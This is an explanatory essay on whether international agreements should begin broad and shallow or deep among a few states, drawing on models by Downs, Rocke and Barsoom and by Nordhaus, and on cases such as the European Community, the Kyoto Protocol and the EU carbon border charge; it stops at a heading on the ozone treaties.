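# Whether international agreements should start broad and shallow or deep among a few

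## What do breadth and depth mean, and what are the two sequences?

An international agreement commits states, or sometimes companies, to act in ways they might not have chosen alone. Its founders must decide how many parties to include and how much to ask of them, and greater demands tend to deter less willing parties. The founders can invite nearly everyone to a modest commitment and try to strengthen it later, or agree on a demanding commitment among a few and admit others over time. Since the 1990s, scholars of international relations have debated the merits of each order, mostly for agreements on trade, the environment and arms control.

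In a hypothetical case, ten states share a polluted sea, and each discharges 100 tonnes of phosphorus into it a year. Old fertiliser plants are closing, so even without a treaty each state's annual discharge would fall to 90 tonnes within ten years. Four of the states depend largely on beach tourism and fishing and would accept a limit of 40 tonnes. The other six would accept no limit below 85. The founders of a treaty could start with all ten states at 85 tonnes or with only the four at 40.

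### Breadth, depth, scope and compliance

Breadth is how many of the relevant states or companies belong to an agreement. It is ten out of ten in one version of the sea treaty and four out of ten in the other. Gilligan (2004) points out in *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?* that a treaty to clean up the Black Sea has no reason to include every country in the world. Counting members can also be misleading. The Montreal Protocol, the treaty against chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, came into force in 1989 with only 29 states and the European Community as members, but they accounted for 82 percent of world consumption of the main chemicals, chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs).

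Depth is harder to pin down. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*, begin with an ideal: a treaty is deep to the extent that it captures the benefits that perfect cooperation would bring. Since nobody can say what perfect cooperation would yield, they fall back on a more practical definition. A treaty's depth is the gap between the conduct it demands of its members and the conduct they would have chosen with no treaty at all. On that definition the 85-tonne limit has a depth of 5 tonnes per state. It looks like a cut of 15, but 10 of those tonnes would have gone anyway. The 40-tonne limit has a depth of 50. (Economists who study trade often mean something else by the word, namely how far an agreement reaches past the border into domestic matters such as environmental standards.)

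Scope is the range of issues an agreement covers. If the ten states add plastic waste to their treaty, its scope grows but its breadth stays the same. Scope and breadth are easy to confuse because authors use different terms for them. Gilligan's article uses "broader" to mean "with more members", while some writers on European integration use "widening" for new members and "broadening" for new subjects. *A Deepening/Widening Tradeoff?* (Bearce, Chernoff and Eldredge, 2021) also separates scope from membership, and treats scope as closer to depth.

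That leaves compliance, which is whether members do what the agreement requires, however little that is. *13 + 1* (Aldy, Barrett and Stavins, 2003), a comparison of the Kyoto Protocol on climate change with thirteen proposed alternatives, separates compliance from participation, which is whether a country is a party. Suppose the ten states sign a treaty with a limit of 90 tonnes. All ten participate and comply fully, but the sea is as dirty as it would have been without the treaty. Aldy and his co-authors warn of this outcome and cite a real case that comes close, the Helsinki Protocol, which required its parties to cut sulphur dioxide emissions by 30 percent. Emissions fell by more than that, but most of the fall would probably have happened anyway. High compliance is therefore weak evidence that an agreement changed anything, a point that Downs and his co-authors develop into a much longer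 critique.

### Why depth is hard to measure

Measuring a treaty's depth requires knowing what its members would have done without it, which nobody can observe. Downs and colleagues suggest two stand-ins, which they admit are crude. An analyst can compare the treaty's requirements with conditions on the day of signing, or with a projection of the trend in the years before. For the 85-tonne limit, the comparison with the day of signing gives a depth of 15 tonnes, while a projection that accounts for the plant closures gives only 5.

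Real treaties show gaps at least as large. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set targets relative to 1990 emissions, so the same percentage cut required different amounts of effort from different countries. Aldy and colleagues put the American target at about 30 percent below what the United States would otherwise have emitted in 2012. The German and British targets of 8 percent below 1990 levels left both countries room to emit more, though they sound ambitious, because reunification had changed Germany's figures and Britain had privatised its coal mines and turned to North Sea gas. Russia's target would have allowed it to emit far more than expected.

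Both stand-ins for depth are less reliable when the trend itself breaks. The START agreement between Washington and Moscow cut the long-range nuclear delivery vehicles it covered by about 30 percent and warheads by 40 percent, which is deep by either stand-in. But both are based on the behaviour of the Soviet Union, which ceased to exist, so Downs and his co-authors doubt that START was as deep as it appears. They are even more sceptical about the Montreal Protocol, since most of the cuts in CFC emissions came before ratification. They quote two economists, James Murdoch and Todd Sandler, who concluded that the protocol recorded reductions the polluters were already prepared to make.

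A treaty's effects can also differ from what its text promises. Bearce and colleagues distinguish depth *de jure*, how much an agreement is supposed to promote cooperation, from depth *de facto*, how much it does. A researcher can find the first by reading the treaty but has to estimate the second from what members do. A state on the polluted sea could keep strictly to 85 tonnes of phosphorus and let out more nitrogen instead. The treaty would still have a depth of 5 tonnes on paper, but algae might grow just as much as before. They describe a similar shift under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the 1947 treaty on lowering import duties, whose members moved their protection from forbidden tariffs to barriers that the rules did not cover.

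### Why states hold back

States that all want a clean sea may still need a treaty, because each does better by leaving the cleanup to the others. Suppose for the moment that all ten states value clean water alike, that keeping one more tonne of phosphorus out costs a state 3 million euros, and that each tonne kept out is worth 1 million to every state on the coast. If all ten cut a tonne, each pays 3 million and receives 10 million, for a net gain of 7 million. But a state that does nothing while the other nine cut receives 9 million and pays nothing. Whatever the others do, a state is 2 million better off not cutting. If all ten act on this reasoning, nobody cuts and nobody gains. Game theorists call the two-player version a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by defecting, but both end up worse off than if they had cooperated.

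In a coordination game, states have no such temptation to cheat. Suppose the ten states have to pick a radio channel for distress calls. They may disagree about which one, but once they have chosen, no state gains by broadcasting on another, so the agreement holds without punishments. Downs and colleagues argue that the important regulatory treaties mostly resemble the prisoner's dilemma, and that the temptation to cheat rises with a treaty's depth. Members of a very shallow treaty gain almost nothing by cheating, so it can hold without enforcement for much the same reason as the radio agreement.

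Free riding means benefiting from others' efforts without doing one's share. Aldy and colleagues note that a state can free ride either by staying out of an agreement or by joining and not complying.

How much a state gains from free riding depends on whether the benefits of cooperation are excludable, meaning that members can withhold them from outsiders. Gilligan's test is whether a state can aim its policy at particular countries. A state can charge higher tariffs on goods from non-members than on goods from members, and it can also vary its visa and extradition policies by country. It cannot set different levels of CFC emissions or biological weapons stockpiles for different countries. The benefits of clean seawater are not excludable either.

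*Choosing How to Cooperate* (Stone, Slantchev and London, 2008) assumes that members can always exclude outsiders if they spend enough resources, and it treats technically impossible exclusion as requiring extremely large resources. This fits trade rather well. GATT members could have bargained over tariffs in pairs and kept each concession between the two parties. Instead, they extended concessions to all members, even though this let small countries free-ride during negotiations, because bargaining separately with everyone would have used more resources than it saved.

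### The two sequences and their alternatives

The argument about sequence rests on the claim that breadth and depth trade off, so that adding members makes an agreement shallower. In the sea treaty, the four willing states have to accept a limit of 85 tonnes instead of 40 if they want the other six to sign. Gilligan sets out the claim about the trade-off in order to dispute it, arguing that the trade-off disappears when a treaty can set different levels for different members. If the trade-off holds at founding, states that want both breadth and depth have to get one of them later. They can start broad and deepen the agreement, or start deep and add members. They could also avoid the choice by insisting on both at once or by giving up on breadth. For the invented sea, the table shows how much phosphorus each path would keep out per year, compared with no treaty.

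| Path | At the start | Later, if all goes well |
|---|---|---|
| Broad-then-deep | Ten states at 85 tonnes: 50 tonnes kept out | Ten states at 40 tonnes: 500 |
| Deep-then-broad | Four states at 40 tonnes: 200 tonnes kept out | Ten states at 40 tonnes: 500 |
| Broad and deep from the outset | Ten states at 40 tonnes: 500 tonnes kept out | Ten states at 40 tonnes: 500 |
| Small and deep for good | Four states at 40 tonnes: 200 tonnes kept out | Four states at 40 tonnes: 200 |

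Both sequences lead to the same result if they succeed. If the second step never comes, the deep start looks better because it keeps out 200 tonnes, against 50 for the broad start. That comparison depends entirely on the numbers. With only two willing states and a limit of 70 tonnes, the deep start would keep out 40 tonnes, less than the broad start. The sequences also differ in how likely the second step is, and this is mostly what scholars disagree about.

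Governments that start broad and deepen later usually begin with a framework convention, a treaty that sets general duties and is meant to be followed by protocols with specific ones. The best-known case is the United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change of 1992. It drew 161 signatures at first and gave industrialised countries a non-binding goal of returning their emissions to 1990 levels by 2000. The Kyoto Protocol added binding targets in 1997, but only for 38 industrialised countries. While governments were still negotiating those targets, Schmalensee argued in *Greenhouse Policy Architectures and Institutions* that they should care more about building durable institutions than about any particular set of early limits, because the problem would last a century or more. He also called the concentration on a few rich countries unwise.

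The columnist Moisés Naím advocates deep-then-broad. He wants the small number of countries whose action a problem requires to strike a deal among themselves, then open it to any other country willing to accept their accession terms, which set out what a newcomer must accept or do to join. The difficulty is getting other countries to want to join. In the earlier example of the sea, if four founders cut a tonne each, each founder gains 1 million (4 million in benefits less 3 million in costs), and each outsider gains 4 million at no cost. A fifth state that joined and cut its own tonne would see its gain drop to 2 million. It will stay out unless the founders can withhold something from it, such as duty-free entry for its fish. Yet even where the benefits go to everyone, a coalition that starts small can grow large over time in the model of *A dynamic analysis of international environmental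 agreements under partial cooperation*. In that model, the narrow, deep agreements are also the ones that last, while the broad, shallow ones are short-lived.

Some agreements have been both broad and deep from the start. The GATT had 23 founding members, about 60 percent of the world's market economies at the time, and Bearce and colleagues accept that it was arguably both the widest and the deepest trade regime in existence when it began in 1948. *Renegotiation-Proof Climate Agreements with Full Participation* (2009) shows that this is also possible in theory, using a model in which every country joins and emissions fall to an efficient level. The agreement holds because members can punish cheating in ways they would not all prefer to call off afterwards. This works only if governments care enough about the future, which is a demanding condition.

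Members of a small agreement may prefer to keep it small. Stone and colleagues give the example of Mexico, which stood to lose its privileged access to the American and Canadian markets if a free-trade area grew to cover the whole hemisphere. The risk of staying small is that harmful activity moves to states outside the agreement. If the four strict states drive their fertiliser plants along the coast to the other six, the phosphorus still ends up in the same sea.

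### Where the debate came from

The political scientist Miles Kahler (1992) gave the argument much of its vocabulary in *Multilateralism with small and large numbers*. He wrote that after 1945 the United States promoted cooperation that tended towards universality. States always had to meet conditions to join bodies such as the GATT or the International Monetary Fund, but poor and weak states could hope to meet them. Meanwhile, theorists of collective action had given reasons to expect large groups to have trouble cooperating. Kahler examined this problem in trade, the law of the sea, the ozone layer and the climate. Later writers took from him the word "minilateral", for cooperation in a small group, and Stone and his co-authors cite him for the view that multilateralism generally works only among a few intensive cooperators.

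European governments were having the same argument about their own Community. It had started with six members, partly because other western European states did not want to integrate their economies as far. The Treaty of Rome would presumably have been weaker if those states had helped negotiate it. Britain traditionally favoured enlargement and the looser coordination that would follow, while France and Germany were wary of admitting others before they had completed the monetary union. But *Synergies and tradeoffs in international cooperation* (2005) examined 24 cases of cooperation against drugs and found that states' preferences for new members, new subjects and deeper commitments tended to go together. This evidence comes from one field and shows what governments wanted, not whether they achieved it.

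Interest in small groups has since grown. *New Multilateralism* (2021) describes governments working increasingly through flexible networks alongside formal organisations, and the World Economic Forum's *What is 'minilateralism' and why is it on the rise?* (2026) links the trend to the retreat of universal bodies. The founders' question arises again with the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, voluntary pledges that 16 AI companies made at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 and that 20 have now made. The longer list of signatories could be the first stage of broad-then-deep, or it could just be more companies promising what they would have done anyway.

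## Why might it be better to start deep among a few?

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, the three political scientists who proposed the practical definition of depth, make the most developed argument for deep-then-broad in *Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism* (1998). They observe that international organisations rarely begin at full size, and that many start with far fewer members than their founders hope for and grow over time. Earlier scholars had asked why states want to cooperate, but had said little about whom founders should admit, in what order and how fast. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom argue that the order in which states join affects how deep the agreement is. Keen states can settle demanding terms while reluctant states are outside and have no vote, and those terms can survive after the reluctant states join.

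### Why an agreement open to all falls behind

The model has 31 states that must settle on one common level of cooperation. Each state has an ideal point, the level it would choose if it could decide alone. State 1 wants the most cooperation and state 31 the least. Changing the level takes a two-thirds majority, or 21 of the 31 votes.

To illustrate this rule with invented numbers, suppose the agreement sets a cut in some pollutant. State 1 wants a cut of 31 percent, state 2 wants 30, and so on down to state 31, which wants 1 percent. If the agreement stands at 10 percent, states 1 to 21 all want more, and their 21 votes are enough to raise it. If it stands at 22 percent, states 11 to 31 all want less, and their 21 votes are enough to lower it. But from 11 to 21 percent, there are not enough votes to move the cut in either direction, so an agreement that starts in that range stays where it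 starts. Downs and his co-authors expect an agreement open to all to start near the ideal point of the middle state, state 16, which here is a cut of 16 percent.

Suppose that every state comes to want more cooperation, perhaps because the damage becomes clearer or clean technology gets cheaper, and that each ideal point rises by one percentage point a year. After five years, 20 of the 31 states want a cut of more than 16 percent, but they need 21 votes, so the cut stays at 16 percent. In the sixth year, state 21 wants 17 percent and votes with them, and the cut rises to 17 percent. From then on, it rises only as fast as state 21 allows. State 16, the median member, would already choose 22 percent in the sixth year. The agreement stays five points below what state 16 wants for as long as ideal points keep rising at the same pace.

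### Admitting members in stages

The voting rule that holds back an agreement open to all can protect one that starts small. Suppose only the nine keenest states start the agreement. They settle on a 27 percent cut in pollution, the cut that the middle one, state 5, wants. They would like states 10 to 15 to cut their pollution too, but if they admitted those six immediately, ten of the fifteen members would want less than 27 percent, and ten votes are enough to lower the cut to 26. After a year, state 6 also wants 27 percent, so only nine of the fifteen would want less. The founders can then admit the six without weakening the cut. They can admit later groups in the same way, each as soon as the new voters can no longer lower the cut.

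| Year | Members | Votes needed for a change | Stable cuts | Agreement that grows | Agreement open to all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | States 1 to 9 | 6 of 9 | 26 to 28% | 27% | 16% |
| 1 | States 1 to 15 | 10 of 15 | 23 to 27% | 27% | 16% |
| 3 | States 1 to 21 | 14 of 21 | 21 to 27% | 27% | 16% |
| 6 | States 1 to 31 | 21 of 31 | 17 to 27% | 27% | 17% |

By the sixth year, all 31 states belong to the agreement and hold the same opinions, whichever way it began. But the agreement that began with a few members requires a cut of 27 percent, while the one that was always open to all requires 17 percent. Twenty members would like to weaken the stricter agreement, but doing so takes 21 votes.

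In the model, members admit a newcomer only once its entry benefits them immediately. They have no reason to accept a loss now for a later gain, because they can get that gain by admitting the state later. They may still give up some depth to admit new members. The founders in the example might accept a cut of 26 percent in the first year if they valued the efforts of six more states more than the lost percentage point.

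The model also suggests that the voting rule should change as the agreement grows. Simple majority rule suits the early phase, when the few members mostly want to go further, because it lets them deepen the agreement without waiting for the slowest. A supermajority suits the late phase, when many newcomers would prefer something weaker. If 16 votes out of 31 were enough in the example, the members would lower the cut from 27 to 22 percent in the sixth year. An agreement open to all from the start would also be at 22 percent under that rule, so the order of admission makes a lasting difference to depth only if the threshold is high at the end.

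Even with the threshold, the advantage may not last. If ideal points keep rising at the same pace, the agreement open to all reaches 27 percent in the sixteenth year and the two agreements match from then on, so starting small has brought the deeper cut forward by about a decade. If ideal points stop rising in the sixth year, the ten-point gap is permanent. This also assumes that every member must make the same cut, which Gilligan disputes.

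### The evidence from Europe and from environmental treaties

Downs and his co-authors first tested the argument on the European Community, the forerunner of the European Union. The Community began with six members in 1958 and added Denmark, Ireland and Britain in 1973, Greece in 1981, and Spain and Portugal in 1986. If newcomers dilute cooperation, the Community's effect on trade among its members should have weakened as it grew. Downs and his co-authors estimated trade from 1958 to 1992 and concluded that the Community had deepened while its membership doubled. Bearce and colleagues later found the opposite pattern in the GATT.

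The Community's experience alone cannot settle the matter, because much else was changing at the same time. The six founding members abolished the last customs duties among themselves in 1968, and the twelve spent the years before 1992 removing other barriers to build a single market. Both steps would have raised trade. The estimates also cannot show how a Community of twelve would have fared if all twelve had been members from the start in 1958.

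The Community's voting rules fit the model less well than its membership does. After a crisis with France in 1966, the members took most important decisions by unanimity. They widened the use of majority voting only in 1987, when there were twelve members. The voting threshold therefore fell as the Community grew, although the model implies it should rise. The accession terms may have protected the early members' bargain more than the voting rule did. Each newcomer had to accept the whole body of existing Community law, so the six never had to renegotiate it to admit anyone.

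The second test compared 20 environmental agreements. Thirteen were inclusive, meaning open from the start to nearly all the states their designers hoped to include, and seven had admitted members gradually. Downs and his co-authors scored each agreement's depth on a five-point scale. The inclusive agreements averaged 1.62 and the gradual ones 3.43. Despite starting smaller, the gradual agreements had also become slightly larger, with 94 members on average against 82.

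Seven cases are very few, but the gap is too large for any one of them to explain. Even if one had the top score of 5, the other six would still average about 3.2. Random scoring errors are also an unlikely explanation, since halving the gap would mean taking almost a full point off every gradual agreement. A consistent bias is harder to rule out. Each score involves a guess about what states would have done without the treaty, and a scorer who expects gradual agreements to be deep could guess in a way that makes their scores too high.

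Selection is a more serious problem, because founders choose how to begin. When only a few states badly want strict rules, they are likely to start small and write a deep agreement, and their desire for strict rules could explain both choices. When no state wants much, a conference of all states can easily produce a shallow agreement. The averages would then differ even if the order of admission had no effect. The sample may also favour successes, because a failed attempt at gradual admission leaves behind a small agreement that no other state joined, which does not look like a case of gradual admission. To find out how often the strategy works, a researcher would have to count the small agreements that were meant to grow and did not.

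The model also assumes that states want steadily more cooperation, at a pace that members can foresee. Otherwise, waiting to admit a reluctant state achieves nothing, because the state will be no keener later. If preferences reverse, the deeper agreement is weakened first. In the example, the cut of 27 percent is at the top of the stable range once everyone has joined, so if every ideal point falls by one, 21 members can vote it down to 26. The shallower agreement, at 17 percent, would stay unchanged through ten such falls. Even then, the deeper agreement would never fall below the shallower one, so starting small does not reduce depth as long as members can only vote. The danger is that they can also leave, as Britain left the European Union in 2020. The assumption of rising preferences is easiest to defend for trade and the environment, where cooperation often creates industries that profit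 from more of it. The three authors doubt that their model suits security.

### What makes outsiders join

The example with 31 states assumed that a state would join when invited. But state 31 would have to make a cut of 27 percent in the sixth year, when it would choose a cut of only 7 percent, so it needs some reason to join.

The European Community could attract new members because it could withhold its main benefit from outsiders. Members sold to each other free of duty, while outsiders paid tariffs. Britain stayed out in 1958 and set up a looser free-trade association with six other states in 1960, but it applied to join the Community the following year. France vetoed its entry twice. When Britain finally joined in 1973, its government accepted rules it had not helped write, including a farm policy that suited the country badly, to gain access to the market.

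A coalition that stabilizes the climate can't exclude outsiders from the benefit, which makes it harder for the coalition to grow. In *Climate Clubs*, the economist Nordhaus (2015) considers ten identical countries, where each extra tonne of carbon dioxide does $25 of damage worldwide, or $2.50 in each country. A country acting alone would charge its polluters $2.50 a tonne. Two countries acting together would count the damage to both and charge $5, and all ten together would charge $25, the efficient price. But as the coalition grows and its price rises, a member saves more by leaving, and it still benefits from most of the cuts the others make. Nordhaus calculates that only coalitions of two or three are stable, and that the ten countries would end up in five pairs, with a carbon price one-fifth of the efficient one.

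Nordhaus calls this the small coalition paradox, and it is a serious objection to starting deep among a few when the benefits of cooperation reach everyone. A few willing countries can begin, but they have nothing to attract a fourth or fifth member. Small coalitions can grow in the model in *A dynamic analysis of international environmental agreements under partial cooperation*, but Nordhaus finds much the same paradox in most of the earlier work he reviews. He also finds it in his own simulations of the Kyoto Protocol, which started from the countries that had accepted binding targets and imposed no penalty for leaving. Every simulation ended with no cooperation.

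### Nordhaus's climate club

Nordhaus proposes to deter free riding by linking climate policy to trade. The members of a climate club agree on a minimum carbon price, which each may reach through a tax or tradable permits, and charge a uniform tariff, of perhaps 2 percent, on all imports from non-members. If members instead punished a free rider by polluting more, they would hurt themselves as well, whereas a country that levies a small tariff usually gains at the expense of the country that pays it. The Montreal Protocol applied the same idea earlier by restricting trade in CFCs with non-members.

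Nordhaus built a 15-region model of the world economy to see how large the penalty must be. In one example, the club's carbon price is $25 a tonne, the other rich countries have joined, and the United States is deciding whether to join. The figures are in billions of dollars a year.

| Tariff on non-members | US stays out | US joins | Gain from joining |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | +7.0 | −1.2 | −8.2 |
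| 4 percent | −8.6 | +35.5 | +44.1 |

Without a tariff, the United States is $8.2 billion better off outside the club. Outside, it spends only $0.3 billion on cutting emissions and avoids $7.3 billion of damage, mainly because of other countries' efforts. Inside, it would spend $11.9 billion to avoid $10.7 billion of damage. The tariff makes joining the better choice. The United States would lose $15.6 billion in trade as an outsider, and would gain $36.7 billion as a member by levying the tariff on countries still outside. That gain would shrink as more countries joined and disappear once none were left outside, but the $15.6 billion loss alone would outweigh the $8.2 billion saved by staying out.

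Nordhaus then ran 44 versions of the club, combining four carbon prices with tariffs from zero to 10 percent. When the tariff was zero, no region joined at any price. At a carbon price of $12.50 or $25, a tariff of 2 or 3 percent was enough to bring in nearly every region. At $50, a tariff of 5 percent secured more than 90 percent of the possible gains. At $100, even a tariff of 10 percent did not bring in every region. At mid-range tariffs, the $100 club produced a lower global average carbon price than the $50 club because so many regions preferred to pay the tariff.

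The last result limits how deep founders can start. A large country that bears a tenth of the world's climate damage would choose a carbon price of $2.50 on its own when the global damage is $25 a tonne, and $10 when it is $100. To join, it would have to raise its price by $22.50 in the first case and $90 in the second. A higher price makes cutting emissions much more expensive but doesn't increase the loss from the tariff on countries that stay out. Founders who can threaten only modest penalties may therefore do more for the climate with a price of $50 than with one of $100, because more countries would join, even though full membership would cut emissions by 72 percent at $100 and only 36 percent at $50.

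The penalties fall unevenly. South Africa joined in only 45 percent of the versions that had a tariff, while Canada joined in 88 percent. South Africa's economy depends heavily on coal, so it faces expensive cuts inside the club and tariffs outside it. Across all regions and all versions with a tariff, 12 percent of the outcomes left a region worse off than with no agreement. If the tariffs are low, most of those who stay out still gain on balance, because the club's emission cuts are worth more to them than the tariffs cost. Nordhaus would also exempt the poorest countries until their incomes rise. But some states would clearly be made worse off by an agreement they had no part in designing, and he warns that the tariffs could damage the world trading system.

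His most questionable assumption is that nobody retaliates. He supposes that governments first amend international trade law to permit the tariffs and forbid countermeasures. Such an amendment would itself need broad consent, including from states that expect to face the tariffs. If outsiders retaliated with their own tariffs, members could lose their gains from trade, which account for much of the result in the American example.

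The model shows little about sequence because it finds which memberships are stable in a single period, a limitation of the early club models that Nordhaus (2021) acknowledges in *Dynamic climate clubs*. In the earlier article, he leaves open whether a club should begin with a grand conference or with a few countries that write the rules and invite the rest. His figures do give the few a reason to move first. With a 2 percent tariff, the United States would gain $23 billion a year as the club's only member, again assuming no country retaliated.

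### The EU's carbon border charge

No government has set up a club on Nordhaus's terms. The closest existing arrangement is the EU's carbon border charge. European factories must hold permits for the carbon dioxide they emit, and the charge makes importers pay for the emissions from producing foreign steel, cement, aluminium, fertilisers, electricity and hydrogen. It applied in a transitional form from 2023 to 2025 and took full legal effect on 1 January 2026, according to the European Commission's *Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism (CBAM)*. Importers pay by buying certificates whose price follows that of European permits. The price for the third quarter of 2026 was €82.32 a tonne, according to Crane (2026), in *SKDM’de üçüncü çeyrek fiyatı 82,32 euro*. Importers have not bought any certificates yet, because sales for 2026 imports begin only on 1 February 2027, as Silva (2026) reports in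 *European Commission outlines CBAM certificate purchase and surrender timetable*.

*A guide to the EU CBAM* (Neder, 2026) explains that the EU created the charge to replace the free permits that protect European industry from competitors with lower carbon costs. The EU is withdrawing those permits gradually. It did not design the charge to recruit members, and Nordhaus thought this kind of penalty would attract few outsiders because it covers only the carbon in traded goods. For example, he notes that American coal-fired power stations are a major source of emissions, but the United States exports less than 1 percent of its electricity, so a border charge on power would hardly affect them.

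The charge does give foreign governments one reason to price carbon themselves. The EU deducts any carbon price that the producer has already paid at home, and its detailed rules name Turkey's trading system (Haas, 2026, *EU sets rules for deducting third-country carbon costs under CBAM*). Suppose that making a tonne of Turkish steel emits two tonnes of carbon dioxide, that the European price is €80 a tonne, and that the EU has finished withdrawing its free permits. The charge at the border would be €160. If Turkey charges its steelmakers €30 a tonne of carbon dioxide, €60 goes to the Turkish treasury and €100 to the EU. The total is €160 either way, so Turkey can raise revenue without making its steel exports to Europe more expensive. But the incentive applies only to factories that export to Europe, and gives Turkey no reason to charge its power stations or drivers.

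Carbon pricing is spreading. The World Bank, in *Direct carbon pricing covers nearly one third of global emissions* (2026), counted 87 carbon pricing policies, seven more than a year earlier. India, Japan, Mauritania, Serbia and Vietnam have introduced new ones, and Brazil and Turkey are preparing theirs, according to Zawya's *Global carbon emissions pricing raised record $107bln in 2025* (2026). It is hard to tell how much of this the border charge has caused. All of these governments acted before any importer had bought a certificate, so at most they were anticipating the cost. The EU also helps other countries set up carbon markets directly, and several of these governments had their own reasons to act.

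The EU's carbon border charge is spreading to more countries and products. Norway and Iceland, which already take part in the EU's carbon market, will apply it from January 2027 (Silva, *EU to extend CBAM to Norway and Iceland from 2027*, 2026). Britain is introducing its own version, which *UK unveils indicative CBAM calculation values for 2027* (Silva, 2026) describes as much cheaper for importers. On 1 December 2026 negotiators for the EU's governments and parliament agreed to add 417 products, made largely of steel and aluminium, from January 2028. This would raise the value of the imports covered from €111 billion to €265 billion a year (EUbusiness, *EU strikes deal to revise EU's carbon border adjustment mechanism*, 2026). Both institutions still have to adopt the deal formally. The deal also allows temporary exemptions in "serious and unforeseen circumstances" (Reuters, *EU agrees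 to expand and strengthen carbon emissions border levy*, 2026), and these could soften the penalty when it hurts most.

A country can reduce what its exporters owe the EU by pricing carbon at home, without joining any agreement. It gets no vote on the European carbon price, so it cannot lower that price as Downs and his co-authors expect members admitted too early to do. But it has also promised nothing. A later Turkish government, for example, could repeal Turkey's carbon price and let the EU collect the money instead.

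## Why might it be better to start broad and shallow?

Defenders of broad-then-deep believe that taking part in an agreement changes what a government wants, so founders who wait for reluctant states to want more cooperation slow that change by leaving them outside. They therefore reject the assumption, in the example with 31 states, that every state comes to want more cooperation at the same pace whether it is inside the agreement or outside.

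The pace makes a large difference to the result. With ideal points rising by one percentage point a year, the agreement open to all took sixteen years to reach a cut of 27 percent. Suppose that membership triples the pace. State 21, whose vote decides, starts at 11 percent and moves up three points a year, so the agreement passes 27 percent in the sixth year. That is the year in which the agreement with nine founders finished admitting everyone, and in the meantime all 31 states would have been cutting by at least 16 percent. (The nine founders would learn from one another too and might go beyond 27 percent, but they are the states with the least to learn.)

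### How membership is supposed to change what states want

Downs (1998), in *Enforcement and the Evolution of Cooperation*, calls this the transformational view and attributes it to international lawyers and scholars of international institutions. He opposes it, and he, Rocke and Barsoom had just made the case for starting small, but he explains the mechanism clearly.

In the sea treaty, for example, all ten states would sign because a limit of 85 tonnes costs them very little. Each would then have to measure and report its discharges every year, and its officials would meet the other nine delegations and hear the same marine biologists. Some governments would discover that phosphorus does more damage on their own coast than they had thought. They would agree to a lower limit, which would bring more measurement and meetings, and the process would repeat.

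Learning of this kind can persuade a state to accept a deeper treaty that it would otherwise have refused. Cutting one more tonne costs a state 3 million euros. If its government believes that each tonne cut is worth only 0.2 million to it, a treaty under which all ten states cut a tonne would bring it 2 million and cost it 3 million, so it refuses. If joint monitoring shows that the true figure is 1 million, the same treaty brings it 10 million. The state would still be tempted to cheat, because cutting its own tonne costs 3 million and brings it only 1 million.

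Defenders of starting broad and shallow rely on trust and norms to deepen the agreement later. Governments that have reported to each other for years have some idea of who keeps their word, and officials may come to see a clean sea, for example, as something a respectable state provides. As Downs describes this view, membership socialises states, so that even their underlying values change.

Four design rules follow. Membership should be universal or nearly so, and should include the states least interested in cooperating, since they have the most to learn. The first obligations should be soft, with few targets or deadlines. Changes should need near unanimity, so that nervous governments know the others can't deepen the treaty against their will. When a member falls short, the others should negotiate with it and help it rather than threaten it, because threats would make governments defensive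 and less willing to share information. The lawyers Jutta Brunnée and Stephen Toope, whom Downs quotes, would replace the word "compliance" with "implementation", since talk of compliance tends to turn a shortfall into a dispute.

Wide membership also gives the rules a legitimacy that a small group can't. States may resent rules they had no part in writing, and refuse to join later even when the terms would suit them. On this view, a small group that writes strict rules and then opens membership to others may find that few join.

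Another reason to start modestly is that governments often don't know how burdensome a commitment will be. Thompson (2010), in *Rational design in motion*, argues that different kinds of uncertainty call for different kinds of flexibility. Members need to be able to revise the treaty together when the uncertainty affects everyone, as with the science of a new pollutant, while a country facing its own uncertainty needs permission to depart from the rules temporarily. Either kind of flexibility lets a government sign earlier, because it doesn't have to be certain first.

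### Downs's objections and his test

Downs accepts that what governments want can change, but he doubts that membership and meetings change it as often as prices and technology do. The commission that oversaw pollution of the north-east Atlantic banned oil-based fluids for drilling new wells after companies had developed water-based ones. Reconnaissance satellites made arms control easier by letting each side check on the other without intrusive inspections. Richer countries also tend to care more about the environment, which would be odd if concern came mainly from deliberation. In their 1996 article, Downs and colleagues went further and conceded that technology, prices, domestic change and ideas had together done more for cooperation than all enforcement and dispute resolution.

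He also asks why a government should have to join an agreement to learn, when journalists and campaign groups carry the same evidence to governments outside it. This objection is persuasive for general findings, such as the effect of phosphorus on algae, but weaker for facts about a particular country, because a government that has never had to measure its own discharges may have no figures for anyone to publish.

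Deliberation can also lead nowhere. Downs cites the long talks between the two Koreas and those between Greece and Turkey over Cyprus. If talking works on some states and not on others, an inclusive agreement means giving up what the willing states could have done in the meantime, which its defenders rarely consider. Downs imagines France and Germany drawing Britain into a weak agreement in the 1950s, and asks how many years of discussion it would have taken to convert Britain to European integration.

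Downs compared the two approaches using fifty environmental agreements from a United Nations register, all in force and signed by the United States. Fourteen had every feature that the transformational view recommends. Seven had admitted members in sequence and had much stronger enforcement. The other 29 fitted neither description. The median sequential agreement was 53 percent deeper than the median transformational one, and nearly a third of the transformational agreements appeared to have achieved nothing. The difference remained when Downs allowed for the number of members. The sequential agreements had also grown by 308 percent on average, equivalent to growing from ten founders to about forty members. This growth counts against the claim that states refuse to join agreements they did not help to write.

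These 21 agreements are almost certainly not independent evidence. The joint test in *Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism* covered thirteen inclusive agreements and seven gradual ones, and this one covers fourteen and seven. Downs worked on both tests in the same years and on the same subject, so most of the treaties are probably the same. The similarity of the two results therefore adds little support to either.

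The test also has problems. The sequential agreements differed from the others in enforcement as well as in the order of admission, so the comparison can't show which of the two mattered. Downs identified the transformational agreements partly by their soft initial commitments, so they had further to go to become deep. He also scored depth by how much behaviour had changed since signing, which puts young agreements at a disadvantage. He reports allowing for size but not for age, and a 1992 framework convention was only five years old when his team presented its data in 1997. Defenders of the transformational model could fairly reply that he measured depth too early. Downs returned to the subject in a 2000 article with Kyle Danish and Peter Barsoom, "The Transformational Model of International Regime Design: Triumph of Hope or Experience?"

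Downs accepts that starting with few members is sometimes pointless. An agreement among European states to outlaw female circumcision would achieve almost nothing, because the practice is mostly found elsewhere. But a treaty against land mines can do good without the major military powers, since many of the states willing to join have mines in their own soil. Where a small agreement can do some good, he would choose it if it is likely to gain members faster than a broad one would gain depth.

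### The ozone treaties

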